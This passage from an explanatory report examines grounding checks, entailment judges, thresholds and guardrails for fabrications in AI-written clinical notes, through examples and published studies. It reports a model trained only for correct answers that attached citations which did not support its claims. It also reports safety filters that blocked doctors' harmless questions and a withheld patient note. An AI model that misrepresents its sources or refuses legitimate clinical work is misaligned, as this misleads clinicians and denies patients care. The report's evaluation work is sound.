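A checker that read the whole sentence at once would have to give one verdict on three supported facts and one invention. Splitting the sentence into separate facts avoids this, but it can lose qualifiers. For example, "Restart apixaban if the bleeding stops" becomes dangerous if the splitter shortens it to "restart apixaban". Dua and colleagues instructed their splitter to keep numbers, dates, negation and other qualifiers, and to write each fact so that it makes sense alone.

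Splitting also varies from run to run. When Dua and colleagues repeated it on the same 200 physician-written summaries, they got 34,080 facts instead of 33,522. The share supported by the notes barely changed, from 18.8% to 18.3%. The variation therefore matters little for an average, but it could matter for a particular note if the claim that changes is the fabricated one.

#### Finding the right passages

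A correct claim can fail the check because the software retrieved the wrong passage. If it finds only the admission note, which gives Mrs Pritchard's old dose of 5 mg, a correct statement that she now takes 3 mg will look false. A claim can also need two passages. "The doctor cut her dose by 2 mg" follows only from the admission note and the third day's note together. Dua and colleagues reduce this problem by giving their checker up to 96,000 characters of notes at a time, but all the support for a fact must still be in one batch.

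Searching more passages creates the opposite risk, that an invented claim will pass. Software usually scores a claim by its highest entailment probability across all passages. If each irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring high, and the errors are independent, 50 of them give an invented claim a 39% chance of passing. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical question-answering model partly on such scores. They penalised each extra search so that the model could not pass the check by citing many passages for every claim.

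The check also needs the same material the model had. In one setup, Ayadi and colleagues gave the models plain-language definitions of medical terms along with the patient's data. They had to include the definitions in the source when they measured support, because otherwise correct explanations counted as fabrications. Masking causes a similar problem. If software restores Mrs Pritchard's name in the draft and then compares the draft with masked notes, claims that contain her name may fail. The software should either check the draft before restoring names or compare the restored draft with the original notes.

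### Grounding, relevance and truth

A grounding score measures support from a particular source. It does not measure whether the text answers the question, or whether it is true. Suppose the doctor asks what dose of warfarin Mrs Pritchard takes now:

| Answer | Passage retrieved | Grounded | Relevant | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 mg a day" | Third day's note | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "She had a chest infection" | Admission note | Yes | No | Yes |
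| "5 mg a day" | Admission note | Yes | Yes | No, the dose has changed |
| "3 mg a day" | Admission note | No | Yes | Yes |

The outdated dose is the dangerous answer, and it passes both the grounding and relevance checks. Detecting it would require a rule that gives priority to the latest note, or including the date in the claim being checked.

A correct answer can also come with fabricated support. Chen and colleagues first trained their model by rewarding it only for correct answers to medical questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with citations that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach references afterwards. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell by only about 5 points.

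When training gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim passed an entailment check, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy stayed at about 75%. These results were measured with a different model from the checker used in training, so the improvement did not come only from learning to satisfy that checker. A supplier's accuracy on medical exam questions therefore gives a hospital poor evidence that the product's citations support its statements.

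### How an average hides a fabrication

A claim's score, *s*, is the highest entailment probability it gets from any retrieved passage. The software can combine the scores of a draft's *n* claims in several ways.

- The mean is the sum of all the *s* values divided by *n*.
- The minimum is the lowest *s* in the draft.
- The share above a cut-off is the number of claims whose *s* exceeds a chosen value, such as 0.5, divided by *n*.

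Suppose Mrs Pritchard's summary has 20 claims. Nineteen are well supported and score 0.95, and the invented allergy scores 0.02. The mean is (19 × 0.95 + 0.02) ÷ 20, or about 0.90, which looks like a good result. Compare it with a summary that contains no errors but uses looser wording, so that every claim scores 0.80:

| Draft | Mean | Minimum | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 claims at 0.95 and the invented allergy at 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 95% |
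| 20 true claims at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |

The summary with the invented allergy has a higher mean score than the one without errors. The problem is worse in longer documents. If 99 supported claims each score 0.95, one fabrication lowers the mean only to 0.94.

A cut-off for the share of supported claims catches every unsupported claim only if the hospital sets it at 100%. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* splits nursing notes into claims and measures the share that the transcript supports. Its strict count of notes with fabrications includes any note that scores below 1.00, while its relaxed count includes only those below 0.95. Mrs Pritchard's summary would score exactly 0.95, so the relaxed count would not include it.

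Scoring a summary by its lowest-scoring claim catches the fabricated allergy however long the summary is. Chen and colleagues used this per-claim minimum in training because a mean would have let well-supported claims make up for fabricated ones. But a single mistake by the checker can then fail a good draft, and the risk grows with the draft's length. That is tolerable if the filter only highlights the claim for the doctor, but much less so if it blocks the whole summary.

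For a clinical document, a list of claims with a score for each is more useful than any single score for the whole document. If a product reports only one score per document, the hospital should find out how the supplier computes it.

### Entailment models, language-model judges and rules

Developers use three main kinds of checker to compare a claim with a passage. Developers can combine these checkers, and one kind is often strong where another is weak.

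| Checker | How it decides | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small entailment model | Assigns probabilities learned from labelled pairs of sentences | Fast, cheap and repeatable | Often reads only short passages; less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Language-model judge | Follows written instructions to decide whether the source supports the claim | Reads long notes and copes with paraphrase | Costs more; can make mistakes of its own |
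| Rules | Compare numbers, negation, dates and listed terms | Easy to inspect; good at small but important differences | Miss unexpected wording |

#### Small entailment models

An entailment model is much smaller than the model that wrote the draft and does only one job. Chen and colleagues used one in training that reads up to 512 tokens of evidence, a few hundred words, so it has to process a long hospital record in pieces. They trained it on general, scientific and clinical sentence pairs, and it labelled 89.3% of a medical test set correctly.

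Ayadi and colleagues cite research showing that such models perform worse on text that differs from their training data, and that some clinical training sets contain wording that reveals the right label, which inflates test scores. Ward notes full of abbreviations are quite unlike the tidy sentences in most training sets, so a hospital should test the model on its own notes.

#### Language-model judges

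A language-model judge gets the claim, the source and instructions for deciding whether the source supports the claim. Dua and colleagues told their judge to use only the notes, to ignore clinical plausibility, and to copy out the exact words that support each claim it accepts. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the notes, and a doctor can read them in seconds. The quotation makes a wrong decision easier to spot, though it doesn't prove that the judge was right.

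A judge's decisions can vary between runs. Dua and colleagues ran their judge three times at temperature 0 with different random seeds, and the share of supported facts varied by no more than about half a percentage point. The nursing study used a temperature of 0.7, which allows more variation.

#### Rules for numbers, negation and time

Rules are useful where a small change in wording makes a large clinical difference. "Warfarin 3 mg daily" and "warfarin 5 mg daily" get nearly the same score from software that measures similarity, but a rule that extracts the drug, number and unit will find the mismatch. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses no large language model. It compares numbers, negation, timing and logical implications in a summary with the patient's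 record, and also measures how similar the statements are. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, its precision was 89% and its recall was 82%.

Rules can also check how certain a statement sounds. When a record was incomplete or ambiguous, Ayadi and colleagues looked for claims without hedging words such as "may", "might" or "likely". A similar rule could catch the draft that said Mrs Pritchard "will switch to apixaban" when she had only agreed to think about it.

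Rules produce false alarms when a word they flag appears for a legitimate reason. Ayadi and colleagues also used software to check summaries for diagnoses that the record did not support. The software flagged many summaries, but nearly all of them mentioned pregnancy only to explain ovulation or fertile days. Once the researchers excluded those mentions, almost no flagged summaries remained.

#### Combining them

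Words in the notes can match a claim without supporting it. If Mrs Pritchard's notes read "daughter allergic to penicillin" or "denies penicillin allergy", a search for matching words would seem to support the invented allergy. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks. Software first tests whether the quoted evidence appears in the note. A language model then judges whether the passage is about this patient, whether it affirms or denies the finding, and whether it describes the right time.

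The system was tested on 4,033 decisions about whether a clinical note documented a bowel symptom or a family history of bowel cancer, and scored against a clinician's labels.

| System | Precision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| One language model, unchecked | 76.4% | 0.681 |
| Older rule-based software | 84.6% | 0.689 |
| Language model with both checks and correction | 84.9% | 0.730 |

The overall score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for every kind of right and wrong decision and equals 1 for a perfect system. The unchecked language model scored slightly below the rule-based software, although it found more of the true symptoms (70.5% against 61.3%). Without help, the full system corrected most of the errors it flagged, and it sent 1.5% of claims to a person. That is a manageable number to review, but it includes only claims the system marked as unresolved, so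 reviewers do not see the mistakes it accepted with confidence.

### Comparing checkers with human judgment

Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to disagree about whether these checks work. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The entailment model DeBERTa-v3-small compared each sentence of the 1,800 summaries with the trial record, and Williams averaged the results for each summary. One annotator then rated 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness).

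Unsupported claims were the most common problem, with an average rating of 1.55. The mean entailment score did not help find them. Its rank correlation with the ratings for unsupported claims was −0.058, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 51 summaries, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.33 to +0.22. The mean score did slightly better against all six qualities combined, with a correlation of 0.304.

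Chen and colleagues got a much better result with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Two physicians checked whether the cited passages supported 300 claims. The judge agreed with the physicians on 91.3% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82, close to the 0.87 between the two physicians.

| Checker | What it judged | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-small, averaged per summary | 51 trial summaries | One annotator's ratings | Correlation of −0.058 for unsupported claims |
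| Entailment model tuned on medical text | 200 pairs of claims and evidence | Human labels | 87.5% precision, 84.2% recall |
| GPT-5.5 | 300 claims with citations | Two physicians | 91.3% agreement |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20 facts from discharge summaries | Five clinicians | 19 of 20 correct |

#### How both results can hold

Williams tested whether an average over a whole summary tracks a rating of that summary, while Chen and colleagues tested whether a judge is right about one claim and one passage. As the example with the loosely worded summary shows, a checker could score every claim sensibly and its averages could still rank the summaries in the wrong order.

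Williams's checker, a small model, also had a harder task because it compared whole sentences, often containing several facts, with an entire trial record. Mean entailment scores were only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which model wrote the summaries, so the checker gave low scores to most sentences, presumably including many that were true. The annotator's ratings for unsupported claims were also mostly low, so the summaries may not have differed enough to show a correlation.

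Another explanation, from Williams, is that a plausible invention gets a normal entailment score because it does not contradict the record. That would be a failure of the particular model rather than the method, because a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts should count as neutral. The entailment model that Chen and colleagues tuned on medical text was much better at finding unsupported claims, but they chose its cut-off on the same 200 pairs they tested it on, so the figures are probably a little too high.

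Agreement on ordinary output could be higher or lower than 91.3%, because the sample deliberately included extra claims that the judge had called fabricated. The evidence was a cited passage from a guideline, a drug database or a research abstract, which is tidier than several days of ward notes. The test closest to hospital use is by Dua and colleagues, but its result of 19 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. They also had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, check 797 of the decisions, and it agreed with 88% of them.

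Together, the studies give reasonable support for using a capable judge to flag individual claims, but almost no support for using an average entailment score to measure how much of a document is fabricated. Williams found that adding research abstracts to the prompt raised mean entailment by 0.0125, a statistically significant increase across 1,800 pairs of summaries. But the mean didn't track unsupported claims, so the increase doesn't show that the summaries contained less fabricated content.

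### Finding omissions by reversing the check

A grounding check misses the change to Mrs Pritchard's warfarin dose because it tests only what the draft states. The reverse check, which tests whether the draft entails a fact from the notes, can reveal the omission. Here the fact is "the doctor reduced warfarin to 3 mg a day". The draft's phrase "continues warfarin" neither entails nor contradicts it, so the software reports an omission.

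Ayadi and colleagues did this with a fixed list of fields that included sleep, resting heart rate and symptoms. For each field with a value, they wrote a short statement and tested whether the summary entailed it. This works well for structured data. Hospital notes contain far more facts, most of which don't belong in a summary, so someone has to decide which ones matter.

Physicians and models often include different facts in discharge summaries. In the 200 admissions that Dua and colleagues studied, the physicians' summaries contained 6,301 facts that the earlier notes supported. The general-purpose model left out 4,210 of these, about two-thirds, and a medically trained model left out 3,601. The general-purpose model also included 3,574 supported facts that the physicians had left out. Some of these omissions would matter to a GP and many would not, but the counts do not distinguish between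 them. A hospital could avoid thousands of trivial alerts by limiting the reverse check for omissions to a few essentials, such as changed medicines.

Statements that something is absent also need a check for contrary evidence. No single passage can establish "no changes to her medicines", because one line anywhere in the notes could disprove it. When Hooman and colleagues' system marks a symptom as absent, it searches the whole note for evidence that the patient has it. It ignores denials and resolved problems, and reopens the decision if it finds a clear positive statement.

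### Source errors and sound inferences

A grounding check treats the source as correct, so it passes errors already in the record, including earlier fabrications that a doctor signed.

The check also penalises correct statements that go one step beyond the source. Chen and colleagues found that most disagreements between their judge and the physicians involved such statements. In one example, the source advised against a drug for patients with an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no dose adjustment. Physicians accepted 82% of these one-step inferences, while the judge accepted 68%.

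The judge's strictness may have been justified, because a drug that is unsuitable below 30 might need a lower dose at 40. The passage alone therefore doesn't establish that 72 is safe, although a doctor who knows the drug may be sure that it is. Flagging the claim lets that doctor confirm it, whereas deleting it could lose a correct and useful statement.

Discharge summaries contain a lot of such material. Only 18.8% of the facts in the physicians' own summaries had support in the earlier notes that Dua and colleagues supplied. The rest may have come from conversations with patients, decisions made on the day of discharge, or the physicians' own reasoning. The supplied material also lacked test results and drug orders, unless a note mentioned them. For 86 of the 200 admissions, the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers cut the later ones. These cuts do not explain the low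 figure, because the share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the other 114 admissions.

A strict filter would therefore flag about four in five facts in a summary a physician wrote by hand. A hospital should run the filter on the model's draft before the doctor edits it, or the doctor's own additions will set off most of the alerts. The same figure suggests leaving the follow-up plan to the doctor, because much of that plan may not be in the notes when the model writes its draft, and the model will often have nothing to base it on.

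## Choosing a threshold and acting on the score

A grounding check scores each statement, and the hospital has to decide which scores are low enough to act on. This was easy in Mrs Pritchard's draft, because the invented allergy scored 0.02 and the true statements scored above 0.9. In practice, the scores of true and fabricated statements overlap. A true statement in unusual wording might score 0.55, while a fabrication that takes most of its words from the notes might score 0.80. No threshold can then catch the fabrication without also flagging the true statement. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the filter more often flags true statements or misses fabrications.

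### What a threshold of 0.7 means

In Amazon Bedrock, the developer sets a minimum score for grounding and another for relevance. If both are 0.7, the service blocks every response that scores below 0.7 on either. The threshold is a cut-off on this tool's own scale, so it means little to someone who doesn't know how strictly the tool scores responses. A threshold of 0.7 does not mean that the filter is right 70% of the time, or that a response scoring 0.7 has a 30% chance of containing a fabrication.

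AWS accepts thresholds from 0 to 0.99 and rules out 1 because it would block everything. It calls 0.7 a reasonable starting point, but only for conversational and reasoning uses on Standard, one of its two service tiers. It suggests no starting point for summaries.

The two tiers can give the same text different scores. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The Standard tier allows for both. AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds when they change tier, but a developer can change tier by accident. Updating a filter replaces its whole configuration, so if the update leaves out the tier, the filter goes back to Classic. A hospital that only meant to reword its "blocked" message could end up applying a threshold chosen for Standard to Classic scores. The Standard tier may also process requests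 in another AWS region, which matters to a hospital that has promised to keep patient data in one country.

Other companies' checks work differently. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a support score from 0 to 1 that is roughly the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. Each sentence counts as one claim, and a partly true sentence counts as unsupported. In Google's example, an answer about the film *Titanic* correctly names the director, then says that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Only Winslet was in it, so the second sentence counts as unsupported and the answer scores 0.54. Google's default threshold of 0.6 controls how well a source must match a claim before the software cites it, so a developer who copied 0.6 into Bedrock would be using a citation setting to decide what to block.

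In its fast mode, the check in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", and the documentation describes no threshold that customers can adjust. The check has a setting for medical text, but the default in the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Quickstart* was the general setting, so a developer had to know to change it.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
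|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Grounding and relevance scores for the response | Support score for the answer and, on request, for each sentence | Grounded or ungrounded, with explanations in a slower mode |
| What the threshold controls | Which responses the service blocks | Which citations the service shows | No adjustable threshold described |
| Suggested or default value | 0.7 for conversation and reasoning on the Standard tier | 0.6 | None |
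| Longest text it checks | 5,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops | 7,500 characters in the 2024 version |

Bedrock can check at most 5,000 characters at a time, about 800 words, so a long discharge summary has to go through in pieces. The source can be up to 100,000 characters. If the software cuts a longer record to fit, true statements based on the missing pages will look like fabrications.

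### What a filter finds in 1,000 sentences

Suppose that 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication, the rate that Asgari and colleagues found in consultation notes. At its current threshold, a filter catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of the correct sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 12 | 3 | 15 |
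| Correct | 49 | 936 | 985 |

The doctor sees 61 flags. Only 12 are right, or roughly one in five, because fabrications are rare.

If 44% of the fabrications are major, as in that study, and the filter catches major and minor ones equally well, about 5 of the 61 flags would be for major fabrications. A doctor would have to check about 12 flags to find each one, and the filter would miss one or two other major fabrications.

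The false-alarm rate is higher per note than per sentence. A wholly correct note of 20 sentences has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false flag, and the chance rises to 77% for a note of about 29 sentences, the average length in Asgari and colleagues' study. If this filter blocked every note with a flagged sentence, it would block most of the correct ones.

A GP who writes about 34 notes a day, at 29 sentences a note, produces roughly 1,000 sentences. If checking a flag takes 20 seconds, checking 61 flags takes about 20 minutes. That might be worthwhile to catch five major errors, but only if the GP actually checks each flag. It would also use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

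### How moving the threshold changes the result

A higher threshold catches more fabrications but also flags more correct sentences. The table below uses invented rates for the same filter at three settings, again for 1,000 sentences.

| Threshold | Fabrications caught | Correct sentences wrongly flagged | Fabrications missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
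| 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 5% | 3 | 49 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 20% | 1 | 197 | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 catches about 3 more fabrications and adds 39 false flags, or 13 for each extra catch. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 catches about 2 more and adds 148 false flags, or 67 for each. The last few fabrications are hard to catch without many false flags because they score much like ordinary correct sentences.

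The best setting depends on what happens to a flagged sentence. A hospital that only highlights the sentence for the doctor might accept 0.7, while one that blocks the whole note would probably need 0.5 or lower. Changing the threshold doesn't improve the filter itself, so catching more fabrications without more false flags requires a better checker or cleaner source notes.

### How to set a threshold

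A hospital can set its own threshold with a sample of its own notes and some clinicians' time.

1. **Collect labelled cases.** The hospital runs the filter without letting it block anything, which Bedrock allows, and clinicians mark each sentence as supported or not. Fabrications are rare, so finding 50 at a rate of 1.47% would mean reading about 3,400 sentences. Reading more of the low-scoring sentences is faster, and so is planting errors in correct notes, although planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.
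2. **Convert scores into risks.** This is calibration. Suppose that clinicians read 200 typical sentences scoring between 0.6 and 0.8, and find 188 of them supported. A score of about 0.7 then means a 6% risk of fabrication in these notes, not 30%. If the sample contains extra fabrications, the hospital has to correct for that first, or the risks will come out too high.
3. **Decide what each mistake costs.** A false flag costs a few seconds. A missed fabrication might cost almost nothing or might injure someone, so clinicians should set the costs by severity instead of leaving them to the supplier.
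4. **Set separate limits for drugs, doses and allergies.** One threshold for the whole note treats an invented allergy like an invented hobby.
5. **Read the borderline cases.** Sentences just above and below the proposed threshold show whether it falls in a sensible place.
6. **Test on new cases.** The hospital fixes the threshold, then measures misses and false flags on notes that played no part in choosing it. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit the quirks of the first sample, and the results will look too good.
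7. **Retest after any change.** A new model, filter version, prompt or note template can shift the scores or the fabrication rate.

#### Weighing a miss against a false flag

Let *p* be the risk that a sentence is fabricated, *M* the cost of missing a fabrication and *F* the cost of a false flag. Flagging makes sense when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

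If a missed error in the patient's social history is 20 times as bad as a false flag, the filter should flag sentences with a risk above 1 in 21, about 5%. A score of 0.7 in the calibration example means a 6% risk, so the filter should flag a sentence with that score.

If missing an error in a warfarin dose is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a correct dose, the filter should flag any dose with more than about a 0.1% chance of error. Even a dose with a high score may exceed that limit, so the filter would flag nearly every dose. The threshold then serves no purpose, and it is simpler to have the doctor confirm every warfarin dose against the medication chart.

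#### A worked case of separate limits

Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, tested software that writes notes from consultation transcripts and grades them before release. Fatehi and colleagues work at Optum, an American health services company. A note passes only if it meets four conditions:

- at least 90% of its claims are free of fabrications that matter clinically;
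- it contains at least 90% of the important clinical facts in the transcript;
- it scores at least 0.60 for putting information in the right sections;
- it contains no critical fabrication.

The last condition is needed because the first is an average. Mrs Pritchard's summary would pass the first at 95% despite the invented allergy. Only the rule against critical fabrications can block the summary, and only if the grader classifies the allergy as critical.

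The team read notes that fell just short of the threshold. Ten fell short on structure, and all had real faults, such as a plan that ignored the diagnosis, so the team left the threshold where it was. Most of the notes that fell just short on facts did so because of habits of medical writing, such as listing symptoms the patient does not have. The team did not consider these fabrications and stopped counting them. That decision is open to question, because "no chest pain" is a fabrication if nobody asked about chest pain.

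The team also applied the conditions to the reference notes that came with the transcripts, and only 32.4% passed. The rest failed mainly because of the completeness rule, since the reference notes contained 82.5% of the important facts on average. A hospital can run the same test on notes its doctors wrote by hand. If most fail, the threshold is stricter than current practice, and the hospital should know that before it starts rejecting drafts.

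#### How sure the hospital can be

If a filter catches 40 of 50 fabrications in the test, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because errors in the same note often have the same cause and the filter tends to catch or miss them together.

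Test sets contain even fewer of the most dangerous errors. A set of 50 fabrications may include only five wrong doses, and catching all five is weak evidence that the filter catches wrong doses reliably. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of them, a hospital would need to test the filter on about 60 wrong doses, and the filter would have to catch every one. The hospital will rarely find 60 in its own notes, so planted errors are most useful here.

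### What to do with a low score

| Response | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block the whole output | A patient chatbot, where no clinician reads the answer first | The user loses everything that was correct |
| Withhold one statement | Long documents, if each statement has its own score | Readers may misread the gap |
| Regenerate | Faults that the model can fix from the source | The new text may contain new errors |
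| Send to a stronger model | Cases that a cheaper model handles badly | More cost and delay, and another recipient for the data |
| Send to a clinician | Doses, allergies and conflicts in the record | Too many flags make people careless |

Blocking works only if the software holds the text until the check is finished. Many chatbots show an answer word by word as the model writes it. AWS warns that in this mode a user can receive an irrelevant answer in full before the service marks it as irrelevant. A clinical chatbot should therefore wait for the score before showing the answer, even if the chatbot feels slower.

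Withholding a single statement loses less information, but the gap can mislead the reader. If the filter deletes "allergic to penicillin" and leaves the allergy section empty, Mrs Pritchard's GP may conclude that she has no allergies. The deleted allergy might also be real but missing from her records. Replacing the statement with "allergies: please confirm with the patient" avoids both problems.

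#### Regenerating the text

Microsoft offers a preview feature that corrects unsupported text automatically. In its medical example, the patient is named Kevin in the draft and Jane in the source, and the software changes the name to Jane. If the software had retrieved only Mrs Pritchard's admission note, it could change her warfarin dose back to the old 5 mg.

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) combines regeneration with blocking in a chatbot for patients. Two graders score each answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for fabrication. Lower scores are better, and the chatbot releases an answer only if both scores are 2 or less. Otherwise the model gets the graders' comments and tries again, up to three times. If the answer still fails, the patient gets a refusal and advice to see a professional.

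In tests on three sets of questions, the system released 98.7%, 99.8% and 99.5% of its answers. The same language model without the safeguards would have met both limits in 84.5%, 86.7% and 60% of cases.

Those figures are weak evidence about regeneration, because the system rewrote answers to only about 1% of the questions or fewer. Most of the improvement probably came from an earlier step, in which a small model sorts the question, asks about missing facts such as pregnancy, and gives the main model instructions such as "do not prescribe". On one question set, that step alone cut unsafe answers from 19.7% to 2.8%. It is also hard to explain why removing the clinical-risk grader raised the share of answers that needed rewriting from 0.5% to 60.5%, since the full system applies the same fabrication test and another one.

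The system's own graders also determined what counted as a good answer. In a separate test on known true and fabricated answers, the fabrication grader scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was weakest on plausible fabrications, which patients are most likely to believe. No clinician reviewed the answers, so a release rate of 99% measures how many passed the graders' checks and does not establish how many were safe.

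#### Routing hard cases to a stronger model

Fatehi and colleagues regenerate a failed note before routing the case to another model. A small language model on a local computer writes the note, and a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades it. If the note fails, the small model rewrites only the sections with a problem. The software copies the other sections unchanged, because the small model sometimes damaged one section when asked to fix another. After three failed attempts, the software sends the transcript to GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI.

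Of 250 notes, the small model got 188 through the four conditions and the software sent 62 to GPT-4.1.

| | GPT-4.1 for every note | Small model first, then GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes accepted | 246 (98.4%) | 249 (99.6%) |
| Notes sent to GPT-4.1 | 250 | 62 |
| Cost of writing | $2.50 | $0.73 |
| Cost of grading | $26.78 | $50.31 |
| Total cost | $29.28 | $51.04 |

The difference of three accepted notes could easily be chance. The total cost was 1.74 times higher, even though writing the notes cost less, because the small model needed more attempts and the grader read the transcript several times for each attempt. The extra cost is about nine cents a note, which would pay for only a few seconds of a doctor's time, so a hospital may not mind. Speed could matter more, since the small model took a median of nearly three minutes a note, compared with one minute for GPT-4.1.

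Routing alone did not keep patient data on site either. The small model ran locally, but the grader did not, so every transcript still went to an outside company.

Regeneration helped the small model meet the conditions, raising its pass rate from 26.8% on the first attempt to 75.2% within three. But some of that gain may reflect how the grader scores notes. In a longer run with up to five attempts, 183 notes went through at least one rewrite. The grader's completeness score rose for 176 of them, but 165 moved further from the wording of the reference note. Fatehi and colleagues explain that the grader gives higher scores for listing every fact, whereas the reference notes are more selective. A hospital that regenerates notes until they pass could therefore give GPs longer notes to read.

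The transcripts were synthetic and no clinician checked the notes, so the 99.6% again measures how often the output passed the grader. The study is more useful for showing that a failed check can trigger a specific next step. Both models failed on one transcript, and in a hospital that case should go to a person.

Sending a case to a clinician does little if the clinician already reads every note and the alert is just one more coloured line. It works better if the software sends few cases and states the problem in each, for example "the draft gives 5 mg, but the day 3 note gives 3 mg". Some conflicts can only go to a person, such as when a patient's account of an allergy contradicts the chart, because a stronger model would have nothing further to look up.

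### When a filter stops a correct answer

False blocks can also harm patients. For example, general safety filters, which screen for dangerous requests rather than fabrications, can block doctors' legitimate questions about overdoses, sedation and poisons.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several such filters on 1,100 harmful medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a free filter from Meta, blocked 98.6% of the harmful requests. It also blocked 6.4% of the harmless questions according to the paper's appendix, or 7.4% according to its main results. The two figures differ much more for Google's ShieldGemma, at 1.3% and 5.3%, so the paper is a poor basis for choosing between the filters. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless questions but caught only 46% of the harmful requests.

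At a hospital whose staff ask 10,000 harmless questions a month, a false-block rate of 6.4% means 640 refusals. The harmless questions in the test came from the American medical licensing exam, so the rate for real questions on a ward could be quite different. The rate will also vary by department. Li and colleagues' examples of wrongly blocked questions concern drugs for breathing distress in dying patients, sedation in intensive care, and toxicology. A filter with a tolerable average rate could be nearly useless to a palliative care team, so a hospital should measure false blocks by specialty.

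A block can also replace a better response. On its own, one Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the harmful requests and usually refused the rest with sensible advice. Putting Llama-Guard in front of it reduced unsafe answers to 0.1%, but the score for safe and helpful responses fell from 96.2% to 1.3% because the fixed refusal that replaced the model's responses contained no advice. Someone who asks about an overdose may be in danger, and a refusal that includes an emergency number is much safer than one that doesn't.

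Fatehi and colleagues ran into false blocks by accident when the company hosting GPT-4.1 refused two transcripts about trauma and self-harm, so the model wrote no notes for those patients. The small local model wrote both notes, and both passed on the first attempt. Complete notes are especially important for patients who have talked about self-harm.

CareGuardAI has a milder version of the problem. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that it may send people with low-risk questions to a professional, which costs money and takes up appointments. In one of their examples, a parent asks what to give a child with a temperature of 101 °F. The unsafe answer gives doses without asking the child's age or weight, while the approved one gives no doses and suggests consulting a professional. Asking for the child's weight would have been more useful than either answer.

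### Whether a perfect filter is possible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter can exist when the rule it enforces is "decidable", and only then. A perfect filter stops all the text that the rule forbids and lets everything else through. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether a given text breaks it.

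An algorithm that decides whether a text breaks the rule is itself a perfect filter. Conversely, suppose that a perfect filter exists. Since the model can produce any text, a program can take any text, search until it finds a prompt that produces it, and then run the filter. The search and the filter together form an algorithm that decides whether a text breaks the rule.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a file when run is undecidable, because no algorithm can predict this for every program. Every filter for an undecidable rule misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

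The theorem gives no estimate of how often a filter errs in practice. A filter could be right about every note a hospital produces even if it is wrong about infinitely many texts that no model will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted text as rarely as desired, but they give no general way to build it. The theorem also does not apply to software that limits the length of its output, which includes practically every clinical assistant. Such software has only finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect filter exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to write it. The theorem therefore neither excuses a supplier's high miss rate nor shows that filters don't work.

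Software can enforce some rules exactly, but not all. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. Utah could have such a monitor check every prescription from Doctronic's software against the approved list of drugs just before it goes to the pharmacy. A monitor cannot enforce "Never state anything false about the patient" in this way, because the record itself may be wrong and no program can tell from the text alone whether a statement is true.

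For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend stating how many errors are tolerable, under what conditions of use, and who reviews any that occur. A hospital might decide that no more than one discharge summary in 1,000 may reach the doctor with an invented allergy that hasn't been flagged. As with Utah's renewals, to show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 summaries by hand and find no such errors.

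## From filter scores to a clinical safety case

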